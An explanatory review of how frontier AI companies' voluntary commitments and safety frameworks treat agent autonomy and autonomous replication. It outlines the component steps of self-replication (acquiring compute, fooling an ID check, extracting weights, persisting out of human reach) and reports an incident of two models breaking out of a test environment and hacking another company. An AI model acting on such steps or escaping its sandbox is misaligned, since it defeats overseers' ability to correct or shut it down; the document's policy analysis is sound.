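# How frontier AI company commitments treat agent autonomy and autonomous replication

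## Agent autonomy, autonomous replication and the kinds of promise companies make

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Since 2023 they have made public promises about the severe harm their models might cause. Groups of firms signed some of these promises together, and most of the large developers have also written their own policies. Much of the text deals with weapons and cyberattacks, but it also covers agents that work with little human direction and models that might copy themselves and keep running where nobody can switch them off. The promises began as voluntary, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them, as the research institute GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

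### Agents, and two meanings of "autonomy"

A language model by itself produces text. An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, using tools such as a web browser, a program that runs code or a user's accounts. The model chooses a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, such as a web page or an error message, and the model then chooses the next step.

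Agent autonomy is how much an agent does without human direction or approval. It depends on the model's ability to plan a long task and recover when something goes wrong. It also depends on the agent's permissions, meaning which tools the product gives it and how often it has to ask before it acts.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use an example to show how an agent's autonomy can vary while the model's capability stays the same. A user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request, model, tools and computer stay constant, but the user's role changes. As an "operator", the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand. As a "consultant", the user can comment on the agent's work or pause it but cannot take over, and the agent draws up the plan and carries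 it out. At the top of the scale, the user is an "observer" and the agent makes every decision. Other scales tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing definitions, describes a 2023 scale on which autonomy rises with the model's generality.

The difference affects what a company's promises cover. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that can copy itself across the internet until strong safeguards are ready. Its newest model fails tests of this ability, so the promise does not apply. The company then builds the model into an office assistant that may send email, delete files and spend money without asking anyone. That agent could do a lot of damage without the company breaking its promise. Conversely, a model that passes the tests would trigger the promise even if the company only meant to sell it as a chatbot with no tools.

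### What replication involves

Autonomous replication means that a model obtains computing power, copies itself there and continues to run without human help. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, broke this down into four abilities in UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for AI agents:

- Getting money or computing power. An agent has to rent or otherwise acquire machines, which usually means opening an account, paying, and sometimes passing an identity check. One of the test tasks is to fool such a check with a generated selfie and a matching fake ID.
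- Getting hold of the weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Companies keep them on guarded servers, so the agent has to get them out.
- Installing and running the copy. The agent sets up the weights on new machines, together with the software that makes the model an agent. A copy that can repeat the whole process can spread.
- Persisting. The copy has to keep its access to the machines and avoid coming back under human control for a long time.

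UK AISI reasons that a model that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate itself, and that a model that can do each task separately might still fail to carry them out in sequence.

The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, comes up often in the early documents. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) uses it for the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new obstacles in the wild. Its threshold leaves out theft of the weights, so a model can count as capable of ARA even if it could never break out of its developer's servers. The coding start-up Magic made the same choice in its policy, which assumes that somebody has already given the model access to its weights. Definitions like these cover what a model could do once its weights are outside the company's control, whether they were stolen or published. Protecting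 the weights is a separate job for the company's security team. A model will reach this kind of threshold before it could manage a full escape, so the definition is more cautious than one that requires escape.

### Why replication came first, and why attention moved

A developer can normally retrain, withdraw or switch off a model that misbehaves, but not a copy running on machines the developer cannot find. UK AISI says replication may be especially difficult to reverse, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* adds that limiting what a model can do is harder once it is able to operate outside human control. Replication is a leading example of loss of control, the wider risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

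Another reason was that the worry about replication and the format for company promises about it came from the same people. The 2023 report was written by the team that became METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and METR introduced the idea of a company safety framework that same year.

Attention later moved to automated AI research, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists both replication and automated research among the dangers that the first three company frameworks covered. In the December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), automated research had joined biological weapons and cyberattacks as one of the three most common concerns, and replication had dropped to a list of things that only some companies evaluate. METR's table shows automated research, under various names, in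 six of twelve company policies. Only Magic's policy lists replication by name, although two others list loss of control, which can include it. OpenAI kept replication as a topic for further study.

The argument for the change is that automated research could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. METR describes the fear as AI capabilities growing or spreading faster than oversight and safeguards can keep up. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) connects this fear to replication, because a stolen or escaped model that can do AI research could go on to improve itself. The paper therefore treats the point at which agents become strong researchers as a natural deadline for having security and governance measures ready. Unlike a replicating model, which has escaped its developer, a model that speeds up AI research is doing what the developer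 asked for, on the developer's own computers.

### Four kinds of promise

Company statements on these risks mix promises of very different strength.

The mildest kind of promise is to test for dangerous abilities, usually before release and at set intervals. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared specify when testing happens. Only seven include a commitment to draw out everything the model can do, which matters because testing done with little effort will tend to find nothing. Even if the testing is very good, the company is still free to continue after finding a dangerous ability.

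A promise to publish gives outsiders something to judge the company by. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has relied heavily on such promises. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with reports that, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Publication can embarrass a company into acting, but it doesn't directly limit what a model or an agent may do.

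A promise to add safeguards at a capability threshold is stronger still. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the company has to do more. Safeguards include monitoring, isolation from the internet, limits on who gets access, and better protection of the model's weights. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked risk area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. How much that restrains OpenAI depends on where it set the "High" threshold and who decides what is sufficient.

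The promise to stop deploying or developing a model is the most expensive one for a company to keep. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, while Magic and Nvidia had them only for development. The companies that signed the joint Seoul commitments of 2024 also accepted a duty to stop in extreme cases, as the text in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* shows.

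These counts date from the end of 2025, and the company that first promised to stop has since weakened that promise. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. On the day of the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the new version moved away from "hard commitments". He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A clarification in April 2026 noted that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, an option every company has with or without a policy.

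Companies do sometimes pause training or releases. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company's decision to pause once doesn't establish what it has committed to do next time.

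### If-then commitments and safety frameworks

Many of the promises about thresholds are if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company will first have safeguard Y in place. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) adds a commitment to delay deployment or development if Y is not ready. Without that commitment, a company that misses its own deadline can continue without the safeguard.

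The Carnegie primer gives an example of an if-then commitment. If a model could talk a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success, then the company may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get that advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Testers cannot run the real experiment, so they use easier stand-ins, such as exam-style questions on biology. A model that fails these is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not have the dangerous ability. The primer therefore suggests acting once a model seems to be getting close to having it.

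Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous AI soon and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the second group thinks signing will require little more than some testing.

In a recent case, OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it began to require monitoring whenever the model ran with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification, reporting that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification required stronger safeguards, but the threshold concerns hacking, and a model can cross it without being able to replicate.

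A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out promises like these, including which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

Frameworks also differ in which uses of a model they cover. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, and external deployment makes the model available to customers or the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for internal deployment, external deployment and models still in research.

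Internal use may well pose a more worrying replication risk than release. A model running inside the company is close to its own weights and to a very large supply of computing power, two of the things it would need to replicate. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), counted internal deployment among its highest-risk activities because it can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. A promise that applies only at release does not cover internal use before then. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical", whatever the plans for release. At "High", it requires only security controls during development, and the fuller safeguards are not required until deployment.

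### Short chronology

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies announce voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House.
- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first company framework; OpenAI follows with a trial version of its own in December.
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes version 1.0 of its framework, the first in the version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.
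- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more join later.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic moves to version 2.0 of its policy.
- 4 February 2025: Google DeepMind issues version 2.0.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI rewrites its framework as version 2, with what OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a sharper focus on specific risks.
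- 22 September 2025: Google DeepMind issues version 3.0, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) present as its most comprehensive so far.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaces its policy with version 3.0; the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows four smaller revisions by 8 July.
- 17 April 2026: Google DeepMind updates its framework to version 3.1.
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) adds a Frontier Governance Framework to match Californian and EU rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.
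- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it will revise the Preparedness Framework again.

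## Three views on whether the commitments restrain anyone

Close observers disagree about whether these commitments restrain anyone. Some think a public threshold changes how a company behaves even when nobody can enforce it. Critics think the commitments leave companies free to do what they would have done anyway. Many policy researchers, and lately some companies, treat the commitments mainly as drafts for law. These positions overlap. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, defends company policies both as a way to push the company to do more and as a trial run for regulation. He has also supplied some of the critics' best evidence.

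### The promises work

The most ambitious version of this view dates from 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed that companies make further scaling, meaning the training of more powerful models, depend on test results. If the tests were accurate enough, development would halt where dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue. *RSPs are pauses done right*, from the same year, argued that people who want a pause in AI development should support such policies as a necessary first step, because the campaign for a pause had no coherent policy of its own.

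When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it set out the "theory of change" behind the original. It had hoped the policy would act as a "forcing function", leading staff to build certain safeguards sooner because they had to treat them as requirements for training or launching a model. It also hoped other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top". A model that reached a threshold would give Anthropic evidence to show governments and rivals, whose help it thought it would need because it expected some of the later safeguards to be beyond any single company.

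In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that a commitment can restrain a company even if the company can rewrite it. He reasons that a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary looks bad if it falls short, and people inside the company will work to avoid that embarrassment.

Karnofsky's main example is protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Anthropic's policy required strong protection for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers developed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products without making them slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the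 same checks. These people answered to different managers and had other priorities, but the executive in charge of the policy could press all of them on the goal because it was in the policy. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure the goal deserved so much effort.

He describes a milder effect from publishing. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it thought it had met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

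A published policy also gives staff and outsiders something to quote. Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and under rules posted in March 2026 they can also make informal inquiries about a possible violation. An outsider quoted OpenAI's policy in July 2026, after two of the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, compared the incident with OpenAI's published definition of "Critical" cyber ability and asked whether the company disputed that its model met it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* OpenAI did not answer directly. Thirteen days after the article, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as possibly "Critical", but the timing alone doesn't show that outside pressure influenced the decision.

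In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, published in late 2023, Anthropic hoped that companies and countries would build on each other's ideas. GovAI counts eleven companies that have since followed Anthropic with frameworks of their own. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard works better than its own at a comparable cost. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes public grades, which could also push companies to compete on safety if people regard the grades as legitimate.

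Companies could strengthen their frameworks by copying each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that took the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, but the top scorer, Anthropic, reached only 34 percent. Companies had been much readier to adopt a framework than to copy the best clauses from each other's.

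Embarrassment can restrain a company only if people notice when it falls short, tests show when a model is near a threshold, and the required safeguard is feasible. Anthropic has had trouble with the tests and the safeguards. It found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, but as the Carnegie primer warned, passing doesn't establish whether a model is near a threshold. Longer studies might, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

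When the safeguards for the next level looked out of reach, Karnofsky saw the policy stop creating urgency. Instead, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. One of the thresholds he had in mind was for automated AI research. His example of the policy working concerns people misusing a model to get weapons advice, so it is weak evidence that the same mechanism will work for models that act on their own.

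Karnofsky now wants companies to set ambitious but achievable goals. He doesn't believe a policy like this will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, though he wrote that before the pauses of August and November 2026. A defender of the promises can accept his forecast and still hold that the promises get safeguards built sooner. That is a much weaker claim than METR's in 2023, when the promise was supposed to stop a company whose safeguards were not ready.

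### The promises leave companies free

Critics first point to financial pressure. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They argued that training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers behind it will not tolerate safety promises that get in the way of returns. On their account, even a company that starts out caring about safety has to act like a profit maximiser to keep that support, so it will discard its safety policy once the policy becomes inconvenient. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, thinks the record since then supports the prediction.

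On this account, the wording of the promises matters a great deal because a company under pressure will use any leeway it allows. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management group SaferAI, found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Executives usually make the final decisions. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves all of them to its leadership, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Safeguards against loss of control scored lowest of all, with a median of 6 percent. Companies tended to describe their research on the problem without specifying what safeguards they would put in place.

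Vague promises are also hard to break. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems, for instance by paying rewards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, pointed out in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a company could arguably comply with a reward scheme that excludes many problems with the models themselves.

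The loose wording would do less harm if someone other than the companies interpreted it. But Max Tegmark, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2024) that AI companies work under a system in which "you get to invent your own safety standards and enforce them". After OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for example, Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached "Critical". He also told Nolan that OpenAI had room to disagree, because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the models may not have used the most severe kind. No independent body settles a dispute like this before a model ships. Outsiders can't easily settle it either, because companies may not publish their test results or even exactly what they tested for, as Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained to Transformer.

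A company can also rewrite its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, allowed the company to justify a release partly on the grounds that it would add little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies reason like this, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own. This can happen even if every company acts in good faith.

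Finally, critics question the penalty for breaking a purely voluntary promise, which is bad publicity. Karnofsky relies on that same penalty, but he and the critics disagree about whether it is big enough to outweigh the commercial cost of waiting.

The criticism of the texts is well supported, but it does not by itself show that the promises restrain nobody. Stelling and colleagues scored only published documents, and they warn that a company with few public commitments may have strong internal practices, or the reverse. They also think loose wording can suit a document meant to help a company learn, but is more of a problem when regulators or the public rely on it. The Future of Life Institute's panel looked at conduct as well as documents. However, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive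 action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel also considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before that year's pauses.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks stay above their thresholds, as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Critics who say the commitments require tests but never limits have to account for this promise. Their best reply is that each company sets its own thresholds.

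Both sides can use Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare models incapable. Gallagher takes it as confirmation that commercial incentives weaken promises. The account does show a serious conflict of interest, but nobody at Anthropic would have felt that pressure if the company had regarded the promise as empty. The promise imposed a real burden, and the tests were uncertain enough that the company could have escaped that burden by changing its finding about the model. This is a good argument for having someone outside the company make the finding, but a weaker one for giving up on thresholds.

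### The promises are drafts for law

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven companies that made the first joint commitments say they intend them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The introduction calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a similar view three days after the announcement. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Michael Depp observed that the administration had so far produced mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would take Congress and international agreement.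 Tim Fist thought the promises were meaningful because the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier models. He wanted companies to be able to prove that they had kept each promise, since a company can do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

Scharre also saw a "gaping hole" in the commitments, which let companies publish model weights as long as they intended to and had considered the security risks. Other people can then remove a published model's safeguards, and an uncensored version of one of Meta's Llama 2 models appeared within a day of release. Publication also matters for replication, because a model would no longer need to get its own weights out of the company. A voluntary commitment binds only the company that makes it, while a law could also bind the people who download the weights.

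People who hold this view still see a use for a voluntary stage. METR, then called ARC Evals, argued in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* that companies can adopt such policies quickly and that regulators can later use the techniques companies try out. Karnofsky adds that, in his experience, policymakers care enormously about which safety measures are feasible without unduly slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require something companies already do. Lawmakers have taken up the idea of a safety framework, but Karnofsky himself says they have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

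Gallagher worries that if the companies' promises are treated as drafts of the law, the law will have the same gaps, and an auditor who checks a company against an easy standard will pass it. She prefers the model of American financial auditing, in which an independent board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also reports a counterargument from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and considers the open wording of California's law a strength. Gallagher concedes that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't think the companies should write them either.

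A commentary in Fortune (2026) backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organisations to judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable limits. They would examine results as well as paperwork. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had defined this in terms outsiders could verify.

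Voluntary commitments are useful as drafts of law only if the law arrives while companies are still following them. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the world would eventually need outside assessments "with teeth". Reporting from the Paris summit in early 2025, policy researcher Peter Wildeford wrote in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary promises were a better starting point than people might think, but that stronger measures would soon be necessary. A year later, Anthropic conceded that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in federal policy. In July 2026, Axios described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

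Some companies now call for legislation themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He acknowledged the critics' central complaint, that frontier companies "largely set their own rules", and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, which shared industry standards would supplement. OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, including some it had previously declined to support.

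OpenAI's call for binding rules is some evidence that it would accept limits, because a company that wanted only freedom would have little reason to ask for them. But the call commits OpenAI to little until a particular bill is close to passing. Two months before the essay, the Future of Life Institute's panel had found a gap between OpenAI's reassuring public messages and its stance on legislation. OpenAI's response to bills that would burden it will be better evidence than the essay.

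### Five questions on which the views part

A safeguard that appears after a promise doesn't prove that the promise produced it. Many of the White House commitments covered work the companies were already likely to do, as FedScoop noted, and Prem Trivedi of the think tank New America told it that they were not "game-changing". Fist made a similar point about security: a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars training a model has a commercial reason to guard its weights. The most informative cases are therefore those in which keeping a promise would have cost the company something it wanted. The three views lead to different expectations on five questions:

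1. What do the texts require? Defenders expect definite safeguards tied to definite thresholds, critics expect duties to test that leave executives to decide what follows, and people who see the promises as drafts expect duties that a regulator could adopt and check.
2. Do thresholds change decisions? Defenders expect a company to add safeguards or wait when a model comes near one, critics expect it to declare the model below the line or move the line, and supporters of law expect uneven results until someone outside the company makes the call.
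3. Do the promises reach agents already in use? Defenders expect companies to tighten limits on agents as the models improve, critics expect commercial teams to set everyday permissions as they like, and supporters of law expect gaps wherever companies did not volunteer a rule.
4. Do companies keep their promises? Defenders expect them mostly to do so and to admit their lapses, critics expect them to keep the cheap promises and reinterpret the expensive ones, and supporters of law expect a patchy record that improves where outsiders can check it.
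5. Do the promises survive competition? Defenders expect rivals to copy the stronger policies, critics expect each retreat to give the next company an excuse, and supporters of law expect the promises to erode unless the same rules bind all the competitors at once.

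## What the White House and Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum say about autonomy

The joint commitments are the easiest place to check what companies have promised, because competitors signed the same text. Three are relevant here, made in Washington in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2026. Several of the largest developers also produce shared guidance through the Frontier Model Forum. The Washington text is the only joint commitment that mentions a model copying itself, and it requires little more than testing and reporting. The Seoul text requires companies to hold back a dangerous model, but each company decides which dangers count.

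### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a revised version that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The White House commitments cover autonomy under red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. The companies would develop a red-teaming programme for major public releases of new models and give "significant attention" to five subjects when designing it. One is models' capacity to copy themselves or "self-replicate". Another is tool use and the interaction of systems, including the capacity to control physical systems. This is the closest reference to AI agents in the text. The other three are weapons, cyberattacks and social harms such as bias.

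The companies did not agree on a test for self-replication, what result would count as failing, or what they would do if a model failed. Suppose testers find that a new model can rent a server and install a working copy of itself there. The company has promised to publish a report on the model that covers its safety tests, though the report may leave out dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose. The company has also promised to "work toward" sharing information about such capabilities with governments and other companies. It can then release the model without breaking any of the eight commitments.

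One sentence in the White House's introduction sounds stricter because it gives companies a duty to ensure that a product is safe before the public can use it. But the next sentence describes this duty as testing products, having outsiders test them, assessing certain risks and publishing the results.

The security commitment might make it a little harder for a model to replicate by copying its own weights. Companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. But the drafters seem to have had intruders and disloyal staff in mind, and an agent working through an employee's account may have whatever access the employee has.

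The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If the frontier moves as companies release new models, a company had no duty to test its latest model for self-replication when that model was less powerful than a rival's. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the signatory's own best model, so it also covers the flagship of a company that is behind its rivals.

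The September text also adds the qualification that signatories give attention to the five subjects "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is reasonable for a company like Adobe, which has little reason to test an image generator for self-replication. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, because a company usually has to run the test to learn whether the model has the capability.

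Both versions tie the testing programme to public releases of new models. A company could build a much more autonomous product without releasing a new model by connecting last year's model to email, a browser and a payment card. The commitment mentions "models or systems", which could be read to include such an agent, but the more specific wording suggests that it doesn't. The programme does not cover internal use.

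The commitments have no end date and remain in force until similar regulations replace them. They don't specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they are similar enough. One signatory could argue that a California or European law has already ended its promise, while another could argue that only an act of Congress would.

### The Seoul commitments

The company commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 go much further. The sixteen original signatories included all seven companies from the first White House group, and Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were xAI, the French developer Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined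 by 7 February 2025.

A copy of the full text is in an archive of AI policy documents, as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The duties build on each other:

1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models and systems before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are.
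3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, including a process for continuing only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line.
5. "In the extreme", it does not develop or deploy the model at all, if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The UK government said the companies would release their thresholds by then too, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". By June 2025 more than a dozen developers had published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

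The Seoul commitments include a duty to hold a model back, which the White House text lacks. This duty can take effect long before release, because a promise not to "develop" a model covers training, and the first Seoul duty covers risks across the model's whole life. The Seoul text lets companies define a threshold by "deployment contexts" as well as by what a model can do, which allows for the difference between a model's ability and an agent's permissions. A signatory could therefore decide that a model is tolerable as a chatbot but intolerable as an unsupervised agent with access to the company's own training computers.

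The commitments that companies made at Seoul do not require them to address autonomy. The words "autonomy", "replication" and "agent" do not appear in the text. It doesn't name biological weapons or AI-driven cyberattacks as severe risks either, so autonomy was not singled out for omission. The companies agreed on a procedure for dealing with severe risks and left each company to decide which risks to list. When the UK government announced the commitments, its example of a risk that a framework might examine was misuse by "bad actors".

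The next day, 27 countries and the European Union were much more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". They also wanted more evidence about models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities" and listed the capacity for meaningful human oversight as an appropriate safeguard.

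The ministers' wording covers both a model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its "propensity", meaning what it tends to do. A test may show that a model can copy itself when told to, but a threshold based only on capability doesn't cover whether it would do so unprompted or to avoid a shutdown.

But the companies did not sign the ministers' statement, and the ministers did not promise to impose it on them. The statement named a risk that the companies' commitments of the day before had not named, but unlike those commitments, it set no limit. The ministers' most definite plan was to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

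Because the choice is left to each company, one that doesn't regard autonomy as a severe risk can leave it out of its framework and still comply. A company that includes autonomy can set a very high threshold. For example, the threshold might require a model to survive on the open internet for a month while professionals try to remove it. A model that copied itself to a rented server and lasted a weekend would fall below that threshold, so the duty to stop would not apply.

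The company also judges whether its safeguards have brought the risk back below the threshold. The signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. A company could therefore raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross, publish its reasons and proceed.

Critics are therefore right that the text lets companies write their own limits. There was a case for this in 2024, because nobody had a well-tested measure of dangerous autonomy and a bad common threshold could have been worse than several experimental ones. The text also sets some standards: it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and companies have to give examples of intolerable situations. Readers of a published framework can see whether it omits autonomy and can ask the company why.

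### The Frontier Model Forum

White House signatories had promised to "establish or join a forum" for developing shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's June 2025 report on thresholds lists the frameworks of those six companies as its members' frameworks. The six do not include xAI or any European or Chinese developer.

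The Frontier Model Forum says its work is to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information. None of this involves setting binding rules, inspecting members or punishing them. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a comment to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, supports voluntary guidelines for agents and describes the Forum's role as developing best practices. The Forum's reports draw on discussions among its members, so they are unlikely to contain a limit that an important member rejects.

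Information sharing may be the most practical thing the Frontier Model Forum offers on autonomy. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its *Information Sharing* page lists "model autonomy" as an example of a capability of concern, along with weapons and offensive hacking. A member that discovered its model could replicate would have a channel for telling the others, who would decide for themselves how to respond.

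The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) covers tests for weapons, advanced cyber threats and "some categories of advanced autonomous behavior". Of these behaviors, automated AI research gets the most attention. The Forum says some developers also test whether models can deceive people or undermine their control.

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes three ways to judge a model. Developers can compare it with an older model they have already judged safe. For autonomous capabilities, the report suggests making this comparison on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers can also test for a skill the model would need to cause severe harm, for example by comparing its performance on research engineering tasks with that of human experts. The third and most realistic method is to simulate a large part of a dangerous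 scenario. The Forum's example comes from biology, where novices attempt safe substitutes for steps in a weapons attack, some with the model's help and some without.

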